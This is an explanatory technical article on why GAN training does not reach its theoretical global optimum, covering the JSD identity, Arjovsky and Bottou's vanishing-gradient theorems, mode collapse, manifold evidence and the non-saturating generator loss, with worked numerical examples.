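# Why GAN training does not reach its global equilibrium

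## The GAN game, its optimum and how it is trained

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns to produce new samples resembling its training data, most often images. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. The generator turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator takes a real or generated sample and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to better distinguish real samples from generated ones, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator assigns a higher probability of being real.

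*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced GANs and proved that an idealized version of the game has a single global optimum, at which the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Gradient training of real networks usually does not settle there. The search for the reason starts with the proof's assumptions, which working GANs do not meet.

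### The objective

Let P_r be the distribution of the real data. The generator G takes noise z from a simple source, such as a Gaussian, and returns a sample G(z); P_g is the distribution of those samples. Both networks work on one quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real samples x, the second over noise z, and the logarithms are natural. The discriminator D maximizes V and the generator minimizes it, so this is a minimax game. Neither term can exceed 0, and V reaches 0 when D classifies every real and generated sample correctly with full confidence. If D outputs 1/2 on every sample, V is −2 log 2, about −1.386.

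Only the second term depends on the generator, and that term contains no real data. The generator therefore learns about the data only through the discriminator, as Goodfellow pointed out in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017).

### The optimal discriminator and what it measures

Hold the generator fixed and suppose that both distributions have densities, P_r(x) and P_g(x). Then V is the integral over all x of

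P_r(x) log D(x) + P_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

An ideal discriminator can take any value at any point, independently of its values elsewhere, so each x poses its own small problem. With a = P_r(x) and b = P_g(x), find the y between 0 and 1 that maximizes a log y + b log(1 − y). The derivative a/y − b/(1 − y) is zero when y = a/(a + b), and the second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. The optimal discriminator is

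D*(x) = P_r(x) / (P_r(x) + P_g(x))

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets D*(x) as the probability that a sample x came from the data when a fair coin decides whether to draw from the data or the generator. The objective does not constrain D where neither distribution places any probability.

Now substitute D* back into V. Let M be the average of the two distributions, (P_r + P_g)/2, so that D* = P_r/(2M) and 1 − D* = P_g/(2M). Each logarithm gives up one log 2, and what remains is

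V(D*, G) = KL(P_r ‖ M) + KL(P_g ‖ M) − 2 log 2

Here KL(P ‖ Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under P of log(P/Q). It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between P_r and P_g, so

V(D*, G) = 2·JSD(P_r, P_g) − 2 log 2

The JSD ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to log 2, for distributions that do not overlap. The objective therefore reaches its minimum, −2 log 2, exactly when P_g = P_r, where D* is 1/2 everywhere. Against an ideal discriminator, the generator's task is to minimize the JSD between P_r and P_g.

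### A case with three outcomes

Suppose the data take only three values: A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. The generator starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the same values. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 at A, 0.5 at B, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, at C. The average of the two distributions, M, is 0.4, 0.3, 0.3. The KL divergence from M is 0.133 for the data and 0.117 for the generator, and half their sum gives a JSD of 0.125.

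If 0.2 of the generator's probability then moves from C, which it produces too often, to A, which it produces too rarely, the JSD falls to 0.036.

| Generator's distribution (A, B, C) | D* at A, B, C | JSD | V(D*, G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.125 | −1.136 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.036 | −1.314 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | −1.386 |

The discriminator's scores were high at A and low at C, which gave the generator the right direction. The scores changed as soon as the generator moved, so the ideal procedure recomputes D* after every step.

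### The optimum as a Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of settings from which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the GAN game, a generator G₀ and a discriminator D₀ form one if, for every other G and D,

V(D, G₀) ≤ V(D₀, G₀) ≤ V(D₀, G)

The global optimum satisfies both inequalities, because no discriminator gives a higher V than the constant 1/2 when P_g = P_r, and V equals −2 log 2 for every generator when the discriminator is the constant 1/2.

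If the discriminator is fixed at 1/2, the generator neither gains nor loses by leaving the data distribution. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a dissertation, shows in a short corollary that even a generator with one fixed output attains the optimal value against this discriminator. Leaving the data distribution hurts the generator only once the discriminator responds, so the optimum holds only as long as the discriminator keeps adapting to the generator.

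For networks, researchers usually use a local version of the definition, in which each network's weights are at a local minimum of that network's own loss.

### The 2014 convergence result and its premises

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training can reach the optimum. P_g converges to P_r if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches D* at every step, and each step changes P_g in a way that lowers V(D*, G).

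For any fixed discriminator, V is linear in P_g, because the generator enters only through an average over its samples. V(D*, G) is the maximum of these linear functions over all discriminators, so it is convex in P_g and every local minimum is global. By the JSD identity, its only minimum is at P_r. The gradient computed at the optimal discriminator is a valid gradient of this convex function, so small enough descent steps lead to P_r.

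Huang and Zhang (2022), in *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, thought this still left open how an initial generator would reach the data distribution. They constructed a continuous gradient flow on densities along which the JSD never rises and the density converges to that of the data. The idealized result therefore holds, so when training fails to reach the equilibrium, at least one of the result's four premises must be violated. These premises are that the updates act on the distribution itself, capacity is unlimited, the discriminator is optimal at every step, and the distributions have densities.

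In practice, GAN training adjusts the generator's weights rather than its output probabilities directly. In the three-outcome case the generator could move 0.2 from C to A and leave B alone, but changing one weight of a network shifts the probabilities of many outputs together. Working with weights also loses the convexity that the 2014 argument needs. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) showed this with about the simplest GAN possible, which has one-dimensional data, a discriminator with raw score ax + b, and a generator cz + d. The generator's term in the objective is the average of f(−a(cz + d) − b), where f(s) = −log(1 + e^(−s)) is concave. Since the expression inside f is linear in c and d, the generator has to minimize a function that is concave in c and d. Deep networks do not restore convexity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning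 and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from September 2026, still classes the usual GAN training methods as practical procedures and not as exact solvers of the game.

Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the gap. They wrote that using a neural network as the generator introduces multiple critical points in weight space, but defended the choice because such networks had performed well elsewhere.

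Huang and Zhang identified another problem with moving from distributions to networks. By their analysis, the standard algorithm implicitly fits one set of samples to another by mean squared error, pairing the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on, although the two sets only need to have the same distribution. This stricter pairing can by itself drive training away from the data.

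A generator with limited capacity can produce only some distributions, and P_r may not be among them. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) showed in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that in that case the game may have no equilibrium.

The premise about densities usually fails, because generators typically start from noise with far fewer dimensions than an image has. Their outputs therefore cover only a thin surface in the space of images, and a distribution on such a surface has no density in that space. Real images probably lie on thin surfaces as well. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) built their explanation of GAN instability on this point in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

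### Gradient steps in place of an optimal discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues judged that fully optimizing the discriminator before each generator step would take too much computation, and expected it to cause overfitting on a finite dataset. Their algorithm instead takes k gradient steps on the discriminator, each on a fresh batch of real samples and noise, and then one step on the generator. They used k = 1 in their experiments because it required the least computation. They reasoned that the discriminator would stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly, but the proof does not cover this assumption. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) calls such gradient steps first-order updates and studies how using them in place of full discriminator optimization harms training.

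The steps can come in two arrangements. Write θ for the generator's weights, φ for the discriminator's, and α for a step size. In simultaneous gradient descent both networks move at once, from the old weights:

φ(new) = φ + α · ∂V/∂φ, computed at (θ, φ)

θ(new) = θ − α · ∂V/∂θ, computed at (θ, φ)

In alternating gradient descent, the discriminator is updated first, and the generator's gradient is then computed at (θ, φ(new)). The simultaneous form needs less computation because its two steps share much of it. The review *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (2020) reports that the alternating form tends to be more stable and that most GANs of the time used it. In late 2016, Goodfellow held instead that simultaneous steps, one for each network, worked best.

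GAN training does not minimize a single fixed function. A step that lowers one network's loss can raise the other's, so the two may keep undoing each other's progress. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) notes that gradient descent is designed to find low values of a cost function, whereas the solution of a GAN is an equilibrium.

### Two losses for the generator

In the original minimax loss, the generator minimizes the average of log(1 − D(G(z))). This loss gives the generator only small gradients early in training, when its samples are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that the generator instead minimize the average of −log D(G(z)), later called the non-saturating loss.

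The discriminator computes its output D by applying the logistic function to a raw score s, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the original generator loss with respect to s is −D, and that of the non-saturating loss is −(1 − D). For a generated sample that the discriminator rates at 0.01, the original loss therefore passes back a gradient of size 0.01, and the non-saturating loss passes back one of size 0.99.

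The minimax and non-saturating losses both push the generator towards higher discriminator scores, and Goodfellow and colleagues state that they have the same fixed point. But with the non-saturating loss, the generator no longer minimizes the quantity that the discriminator maximizes, so the game is not zero-sum and the JSD identity no longer describes the generator's objective.

### Mode collapse

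Mode collapse is a failure where the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same few outputs, so it covers only some of the kinds of data in the training set. A GAN trained on photographs of many dog breeds might produce images of one dog from several angles. Goodfellow's tutorial describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common.

The three-outcome case shows one way this can arise. Suppose the discriminator is fixed at its first optimum, where it scores A at 0.75, B at 0.50 and C at 0.17. The generator's original loss is then log 0.25 = −1.386 for an output of A, −0.693 for B and −0.182 for C, so its best reply is to put all the probability on A. But A makes up only 60 percent of the data, and this reply has a JSD of 0.164, worse than the 0.125 the generator started with. Once the discriminator is trained to its new optimum, it scores A at 0.375 and both B and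 C at 1, and the generator's best reply puts no probability on A.

The 2018 dissertation proves the general version: against any fixed continuous discriminator on a closed and bounded data space, an optimal generator sends every noise input to a point with the highest score. The solution therefore depends on the order of play. It is the data distribution if the generator is optimized against the discriminator's best response, but a single point if the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator. Gradient steps are too small to reach either solution at once. Goodfellow's tutorial argues that simultaneous gradient descent does not clearly favour the first order and often behaves like the second. In its example, a toy GAN trained on a ring of Gaussian clusters produced one cluster at a time, moving on as the discriminator learned to reject each. The tutorial also argues that the JSD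 is probably not the cause, since GANs trained on other divergences still produce only a few modes.

The 2014 proof therefore leaves three questions open for two actual networks. Does their game have an equilibrium? If so, does the generator's gradient point towards it? If it does, do the updates settle there or keep moving around it?

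## Why a near-perfect discriminator leaves the generator without a gradient

The 2014 convergence proof suggests training the discriminator to its optimum, moving the generator one small step, and repeating. In January 2017 Arjovsky and Bottou reported that this fails in practice, because the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better. They also found that when they trained a discriminator to convergence, its error went to 0, and so did V. This was odd because, by the JSD identity, the highest V any discriminator can reach against a fixed generator is 2·JSD − 2 log 2, which is below 0 if real and generated images overlap even partly. A V of 0 corresponds to a JSD of log 2, the value for two distributions that do not overlap at all.

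The explanation is geometric. It starts with a lemma about what a generator can produce, and four theorems then give the consequences for the discriminator and the generator's gradient.

### The generator's outputs have no volume

In Lemma 1, Arjovsky and Bottou consider generators built from ordinary network layers, which alternate a linear map (with an offset) with a simple function such as a rectifier or a sigmoid. They prove that the outputs of such a generator lie in a countable collection of manifolds (curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts), none of which has more dimensions than the noise. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the data, the outputs have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the data space.

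Suppose a generator built from rectifiers turns a single random number z into a point in the plane. A rectifier passes a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As long as the same rectifiers stay switched on, the whole network is linear, so the output moves along a straight line as z changes. When a rectifier switches, the line bends. The outputs therefore form a bent line, which has no area however many bends it has. In general, a network with N rectifiers has at most 2^N on-off patterns, and each pattern contributes one flat piece with no more dimensions than the noise. A generator that turns 100 random numbers, a common choice, into a 64 by 64 pixel colour image produces pieces of at most 100 dimensions in a space of 12,288.

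The proof needs more than a count of dimensions, because a continuous curve can pass through every point of a square, as a Peano curve does. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (Sinn and Rawat, 2017) uses such curves to show that a continuous generator can reproduce any of a broad class of data distributions exactly from one uniform random number. The paper presents this as a correction to Goodfellow's tutorial, which required the noise to have at least as many dimensions as the data for the generator to cover the whole space. But space-filling curves are not differentiable, and Lemma 1 rules them out for networks with the usual layers.

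### Perfect discriminators for two lines

Theorem 2.1 covers the case where the two supports lie in disjoint closed and bounded sets, which leaves a gap of some width δ between them. Arjovsky and Bottou construct a discriminator that outputs 1 everywhere within δ/3 of the real set, 0 everywhere within δ/3 of the generated set, and changes smoothly in between. It is a perfect discriminator, with accuracy 1 and V equal to 0. Its output is 0 throughout a small ball around each generated sample, so moving the sample slightly does not change its score, and the gradient of the discriminator at that sample is zero.

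Zhou, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Continuity in Generative Adversarial Nets*, discuss an example with two parallel segments. The data lie evenly along the vertical segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and the generator's samples lie evenly along the one from (1, 0) to (1, 1). A perfect discriminator can output 1 to the left of x = 1/3 and 0 to the right of x = 2/3, so that its output changes only in the strip between, where neither distribution has samples. The generated point (1, 0.4) should move left, but the discriminator gives the same score to (0.99, 0.4), so the generator gets no gradient toward the data.

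Theorem 2.2 extends this to supports that meet. If the generator's segment is instead horizontal and crosses the data segment at its midpoint, the two share one point, which has no length and therefore has probability zero under both distributions. A generated point at distance t from the crossing is also at distance t from the data segment, which leaves room around it for a ball of radius t/3 on which the discriminator is constant. The balls shrink towards the crossing, but every other point on the two segments has one. The discriminator is again perfect, and its gradient is zero at almost every point of both segments.

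The theorem excludes the case where the two segments overlap along a stretch of the same line, because real and generated samples mix there and no discriminator can separate them. Arjovsky and Bottou exclude it by requiring that the manifolds do not "perfectly align". Two manifolds perfectly align if, at some point where they meet, their directions together do not span the whole space. Two crossing lines in the plane do not perfectly align, because their directions span the plane. The requirement is stricter than necessary, since a line that touches a circle at one point counts as aligned with it, although a discriminator could still tell samples on the two apart.

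Lemma 2 justifies the exclusion. If each manifold is shifted by its own random amount, however small, then with probability 1 the two do not perfectly align. By Lemma 3, any remaining intersection has fewer dimensions than either manifold, so it has probability zero under both distributions as long as each is spread continuously over its manifold.

Random shifts are a poor model of training, however, because the generator's updates are supposed to bring its surface onto that of the data. At the global optimum the two surfaces are perfectly aligned, so the theorems apply only to generators that have not reached it, including very good ones. An exact match of two surfaces in thousands of dimensions seems unlikely at any finite point in training, but Lemma 2 does not prove that for a trained generator.

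A smaller mismatch is that Lemma 1 gives a countable collection of manifolds, whereas Theorem 2.2 assumes a single closed one for each distribution. Sinn and Rawat proved a more general version that does not involve manifolds. It requires only that the two supports overlap on a set of measure zero and have thin edges.

### A divergence that does not register distance

Theorem 2.3 shows that, under the conditions of Theorem 2.2, the JSD between the two distributions is exactly log 2 and both KL divergences between them are infinite. The JSD value follows from the JSD identity, because a perfect discriminator makes the training objective V equal to 0.

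In this example, the data lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). In each row below, the generator spreads its samples evenly over a different segment of length 1.

| Generator's segment | JSD | V(D*, G) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel, 1 to the right | 0.693 | 0 |
| Parallel, 0.001 to the right | 0.693 | 0 |
| Horizontal, crossing at the midpoint | 0.693 | 0 |
| On the same line, 0.5 too high | 0.347 | −0.693 |
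| Identical | 0 | −1.386 |

V is 0 whether the generator's parallel segment is one unit from the data or one thousandth of a unit, and it drops abruptly to its minimum when the two coincide. The gradient is therefore zero on both sides of the drop, and gradient descent cannot move the generator toward the data. The JSD falls gradually only if the generator is already on the same line as the data and slides along it. In the earlier three-outcome case, the divergence gave useful guidance because the data and generator put their probability on the same three values.

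Arjovsky and Bottou concluded that a generator's samples can look very good while the divergence from the data remains at its maximum.

### How small the generator's gradient becomes

A real discriminator is never exactly optimal, so Theorem 2.4 is about one that is close. Let D* be the perfect discriminator, and suppose that at every point x the difference between D(x) and D*(x), plus the difference between their gradients, is below ε. Let M be a bound on how strongly the generator's outputs react to its weights: the root mean square, over the noise, of the size of the derivatives of G(z) with respect to θ. Then, under the original loss, the size of the generator's gradient is less than

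M · ε / (1 − ε)

The proof uses the chain rule. For one noise input z with output x = G(z), the gradient of log(1 − D(x)) with respect to the generator's weights is minus the gradient of D at x, times the derivatives of x with respect to the weights, divided by 1 − D(x). At a generated sample, D* and its gradient are both 0, so the gradient of D is smaller than ε and 1 − D(x) is larger than 1 − ε. Averaging over the noise then bounds the generator's gradient by Mε/(1 − ε).

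| ε | Upper bound on the generator's gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 M |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 M |
| 0.001 | 0.001001 M |

For small ε, the bound on the generator's gradient is approximately M·ε, so it is about ten times smaller when the discriminator is ten times closer to perfect. As ε approaches zero, the gradient does too.

This is only an upper bound, and M, which depends on the generator's weights, can be large. If M were 1,000, the bound would still allow a gradient of size 10 at ε = 0.01. The theorem guarantees that the gradient eventually vanishes, but it doesn't show how soon that happens in a real network.

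Its condition is also hard to meet. A discriminator with accuracy 1 may not meet it, since its output could be close to 0 on all generated samples and still vary steeply around them. No ordinary network meets it where the two manifolds cross, because D* is 1 and 0 at points arbitrarily close together there, and a continuous function cannot stay within less than 1/2 of both values. This exception matters little for images. Arjovsky and Bottou's proof of Lemma 2 shows that if the dimensions of two manifolds add up to less than the dimension of the space, random shifts almost surely leave them with no common point. Two curves in a room usually miss each other, and a 100-dimensional surface in a space of 12,288 pixel values has far more room to miss the data manifold.

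The gradient that reaches a generated sample is the product of two factors: the slope of the generator's loss with respect to the raw score s, which has size D under the original loss, and the gradient of s itself. Zhou and colleagues use this split to separate problems with the gradient's size from problems with its direction. Take one-dimensional data from a Gaussian centred at 0 and generated samples from one centred at 10, both with standard deviation 1. Their densities are positive everywhere, so none of the theorems above applies. The optimal raw score is log(P_r/P_g), which is 50 − 10x. Its slope is −10, so the gradient has the correct direction, moving samples towards lower x. But at x = 10 the score is −50 and D* is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the original loss passes back a gradient of only about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

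When the real and generated distributions have separate supports, the gradient also gives the generator no useful direction. An unrestricted optimal discriminator's value at each point depends only on the two densities at that point, so its value at a generated sample carries no information about where the real samples are. Zhou and colleagues consider this the more fundamental failure, because switching to another generator loss, such as the non-saturating one, changes only the gradient's size.

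### Experiments with a frozen generator

The theorems establish that a perfect discriminator exists, but not that gradient training finds it. Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on a DCGAN (deep convolutional GAN), a widely used design for image generation. They trained three versions, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data), then froze each generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch.

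In all three cases, the new discriminator's error quickly fell towards 0 and its accuracy reached 1, to within numerical precision, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose samples Arjovsky and Bottou describe as remarkably good. In some cases, accuracy reached 1 in fewer than 50 iterations. The plotted values are running averages, so the true rise was probably faster.

A second test used the same procedure and measured the gradient that the original loss would pass to the frozen generator. The gradient shrank throughout the discriminator's training. In the fastest case it fell by a factor of 100,000 within 4,000 iterations, which left practically no gradient for the generator.

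The experiment is direct evidence that a good discriminator leaves the generator without a gradient, and it measures how quickly the gradient shrinks, which Theorem 2.4 does not specify. It is weaker evidence for the geometric explanation, because distributions whose supports overlap fully can also produce a nearly perfect discriminator if they are far apart, as in the Gaussian example. A consistent flaw in the generated images, such as a texture that real photographs lack, would have the same effect in the experiment as supports that never meet.

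The test also differs from normal training, in which the generator keeps moving and the discriminator has to follow. In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) compared the two situations. They trained a GAN on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, until it produced good images, then continued from that checkpoint in two ways. With the generator frozen, the discriminator quickly became nearly perfect, and its loss dropped to near zero. When both networks kept training together, the loss stayed roughly stable over the same number of iterations, although it would diverge after a long time. They conclude that simultaneous training holds the discriminator back, and that GANs produce good results because of this.

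### Do images lie on thin surfaces?

Lemma 1 proves that the generator's outputs lie on thin surfaces. For real images, Arjovsky and Bottou relied on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data concentrate near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The survey *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) treats the hypothesis as a critical assumption that needs justification.

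Some of the evidence that images lie on low-dimensional manifolds is indirect. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) cites results that the difficulty of learning a distribution grows exponentially with the dimension of its support. If images varied in thousands of independent ways, deep networks should not be able to learn their distribution from the available datasets. The 2024 survey adds that generative models capable of learning low-dimensional manifolds, including diffusion models, tend to work better in practice.

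Researchers also measure the dimension directly. Some methods count how many data points fall inside a ball as its radius grows. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compared eight estimators on image sets whose dimension researchers think they know. One set has 698 grey images of a sculpted face, which differ in two camera angles and one lighting direction, so its dimension should be 3. The estimates ran from 3.5 to 25.7. For 6,742 handwritten examples of the digit 1, with a presumed dimension between 8 and 11, they ran from 7.9 to 84.7. The methods can disagree by a factor of ten, but even the highest estimates are far below the number of pixels, which is 4,096 for the faces and 784 for the digits.

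The measured dimension of noisy data depends on scale. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper, illustrates this with points scattered around a curve. From a distance the points look one-dimensional, but at closer range the scatter makes them look two- and then three-dimensional. *3L-D* (2026), which presents photographs taken at decreasing light levels, found the same effect in images. The clean daylight photographs had a low dimension, while sensor noise in the dark ones added random directions at the finest scale.

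Strictly speaking, then, noisy photographs may fill every dimension of the image space, and Theorem 2.2 would not cover them. A perfect discriminator would still exist. If the data have a density, a real image has probability zero of falling in any set without volume. By Lemma 1 the generator's outputs form such a set, so the JSD is still log 2. The discriminator has to output 0 in a thin shell around the generator's surface and 1 elsewhere, and the shell can be thin enough to contain hardly any real images. The argument for a saturated JSD therefore depends mainly on the generator's low-dimensional noise input. The shape of the data affects how easily a network can learn the boundary.

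Real images may also lie on several separate surfaces. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which each class of images appeared to have its own separate, connected support, with a dimension that varied by class. *3L-D* found no sign of such separate surfaces in the photographs it studied, where noise explained the differences in dimension.

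If the data do lie on separate surfaces, the generator also cannot match their support. An ordinary generator is a continuous function of noise drawn from a connected region, so its outputs form one connected set. It can give very little probability to the outputs between, say, cats and trucks, but it cannot eliminate them. A discriminator can therefore always gain a little by marking those outputs as generated.

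### Can a finite network get close to D*?

Some theorists have argued that real discriminators stay away from the pathological optimum because they have a fixed number of weights, whereas the perfect discriminators in the theorems can take any shape. Schäfer and colleagues replied that modern networks can fit even random labels, and that the discriminator approached perfect accuracy in both their own experiment and Arjovsky and Bottou's.

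*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proves that, for n real and m generated samples with d values each, a discriminator with one hidden layer and a number of weights proportional to d(m + n) can score every real training sample above 1/2 and every generated one below it, by a fixed margin. For real datasets this can mean up to hundreds of millions of weights, which the paper describes as comparable to the discriminators then in use. Deep networks can do this with fewer.

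Their analysis also gives a cause unrelated to manifolds, which is that training uses a finite set of real images. With probability 1, two finite samples from continuous distributions share no points, even if the distributions are identical. The best possible discriminator on these samples therefore outputs 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one, even at the global optimum, where the theoretical D* is 1/2.

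Sinn and Rawat had derived the same result in 2017. At each sample point, their optimal discriminator outputs the fraction of samples there that are real, and its value between sample points is arbitrary. They called the finite sample the primary reason for vanishing gradients, and a much simpler one than geometry, but noted that limited capacity and incomplete training weaken the effect.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues illustrated the difference by training a small discriminator with two hidden layers for 10,000 iterations on samples from two Gaussian distributions. Its output surface followed the individual samples and looked very different from the true D*, even when they used more samples.

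The discriminator's fast learning in the frozen-generator test suggests that memorization is not the whole explanation. Fifty iterations at usual batch sizes cover a few thousand images, and a new discriminator would be processing most of them for the first time. To classify them all correctly, it must use something that generated images have in common. The finite sample of real images matters more late in training, when the generator's flaws are small and the discriminator has processed the same real images many times.

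Thanh-Tung and colleagues also show that a very good discriminator, though flat around the samples, is extremely steep between them. If a generated point moves towards a real one while the discriminator keeps a fixed margin between their scores, the score has to change by the same amount over an ever shorter distance, so the slope somewhere between them grows without limit. If an update moves one generated sample into the steep part, its gradient can outweigh all the others in the batch and push many samples in the same direction, which appears as mode collapse.

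In ordinary training the discriminator often does not become near-perfect. Thanh-Tung and colleagues state that alternating gradient descent cannot keep the discriminator optimal on its training samples if both networks use the same learning rate and the update ratio is fixed. They prove this for the linear case. The discriminator's quality in practice therefore depends on how much the user chooses to train it between generator steps.

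### Is the optimal generator out of reach?

Theorems 2.1 and 2.2 in Arjovsky and Bottou's paper show that a perfect discriminator exists, and the frozen-generator experiments show that gradient steps come very close to one. When the generator is also training, the MNIST comparison shows that the discriminator can stay well short of perfect. The paper is often summarized as showing that training can reach an optimal discriminator but usually not an optimal generator, and the claim about the discriminator is fair only if the generator is fixed.

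The paper shows that the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection, but no theorem shows that this keeps the generator from reaching the optimum. Theorem 2.4 bounds the size of the gradient for one loss, at one setting of the weights, when the discriminator is already close to perfect, so it does not establish where the generator ends up. Perfect discriminators exist for both terrible and excellent generators, and the theorems do not cover the only optimal generator, because its surface coincides with that of the data. Generators may well miss the optimum most of the time, but that is an observation about training, and it has other possible causes, such as limited capacity or the lack of an equilibrium.

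A missing gradient under these conditions does not rule out progress under others. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, 2017) tested the parallel-lines case with real networks and the non-saturating loss. The generator started on a line that did not touch the data's line, and training moved it onto the data's line, although the JSD has no useful gradient while the lines are apart. The paper concluded that GAN training is not the same as gradient descent on a divergence and may avoid problems that such descent would have.

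This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that the gradient of an optimal discriminator carries no information about where the data lie. Their claim concerns an unrestricted discriminator at its exact optimum, where it can be completely flat around the generated samples. Fedus and colleagues used a small network that took five gradient steps for each generator step. Such a network can keep some slope between the two lines, which the generator can follow.

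Accurate restatements of Arjovsky and Bottou's result describe only the gradient signal that reaches the generator. The overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) identifies a discriminator loss that quickly converges to zero as a symptom of unstable training, one that leaves the generator without a reliable gradient. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimal discriminator as steep between the two supports and nearly flat around the generated samples. It reports that vanishing gradients still affect adversarial flow models, a recent family of image generators trained against a discriminator, and that these models rely on gradient penalties, augmentation of the discriminator's inputs and discriminator resets to control the problem.

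## The alternative generator loss and its unstable gradients

Most GANs do not use the original generator loss, whose gradient vanishes. As Fedus and colleagues point out, the 2014 paper's published experiments already used the non-saturating loss, −log D, and later implementations followed. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still describes it as the usual choice. The bound in Theorem 2.4 does not cover this loss, so Arjovsky and Bottou analysed it separately. They concluded that it avoids the vanishing gradient but makes the updates unstable and favours generators that leave out parts of the data.

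### How −log D keeps the gradient alive

The original loss multiplies the gradient of the raw score s by a factor of size D, and the non-saturating loss multiplies it by a factor of size 1 − D. Both factors come from the slope of D with respect to s, which is D(1 − D), or 0.0099 at D = 0.01. Differentiating log(1 − D) divides this slope by 0.99, which gives 0.01, whereas differentiating −log D divides it by 0.01, which gives 0.99. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) derives the factor 1 − D in the same way for any value of D.

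In the earlier example of two Gaussians centred at 0 and 10, the original loss gave almost no gradient at x = 10. The non-saturating loss gives a gradient of size 10 there, the full slope of the raw score. At D = 0.99, the non-saturating loss multiplies the slope by only 0.01, while the original loss multiplies it by 0.99. Fedus and colleagues consider this small gradient harmless because such samples have already reached the region where the data lie.

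### Theorem 2.5: what the loss minimizes

By the JSD identity, a generator that uses the original loss against an optimal discriminator follows the gradient of 2·JSD. Theorem 2.5 gives the corresponding quantity for −log D. Assume that both distributions have densities, let θ₀ be the generator's current weights and P_g₀ its current distribution, and hold the discriminator fixed at its optimum D* for θ₀. The optimal raw score is log(D*/(1 − D*)), which equals log(P_r/P_g₀), so

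−log D* = log(P_g₀/P_r) − log(1 − D*)

The second term on the right is the original loss with its sign reversed, so it contributes the gradient of −2·JSD. The first term is close to a KL divergence. For a generator with other weights θ and distribution P_g,

KL(P_g ‖ P_r) = E[log(P_g₀(x)/P_r(x))] + KL(P_g ‖ P_g₀)

where the average runs over samples x from P_g. The last term is zero at θ₀ and never negative, so its gradient at θ₀ is zero. (Arjovsky and Bottou print this term with a minus sign, which does not affect the result.) The generator's step therefore follows the gradient of

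KL(P_g ‖ P_r) − 2·JSD(P_g, P_r)

The equality holds only at θ₀. After the generator moves, the discriminator has to reach its new optimum before the theorem applies again.

KL(P_g ‖ P_r) is an average over generated samples, so it is large if the generator produces samples that are very unlikely under the data distribution, but a kind of data that the generator never produces adds no term to it. Maximum-likelihood training minimizes the opposite divergence, KL(P_r ‖ P_g), which penalizes missing data heavily and implausible samples lightly.

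For example, suppose the data take the values A and B with probability 0.4995 each, and an implausible value C with probability 0.001. One generator produces only A, and another produces C half the time.

| Generator's distribution (A, B, C) | JSD | KL(P_r ‖ P_g) | KL(P_g ‖ P_r) | KL(P_g ‖ P_r) − 2·JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.216 | infinite | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.212 | 0.69 | 2.76 | 2.34 |

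The JSD is almost the same for the two generators, but the quantity in Theorem 2.5 is about nine times higher for the one that produces implausible samples than for the one that misses half the data. Arjovsky and Bottou took this as the explanation for the common observation that stably trained GANs produce good-looking samples but drop modes.

They also thought that the minus sign in front of the JSD looked like a fault, since it seems to push the two distributions apart. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, showed that it is not one. With M as the average of the two distributions, the expression in Theorem 2.5 simplifies to

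2·KL(M ‖ P_r)

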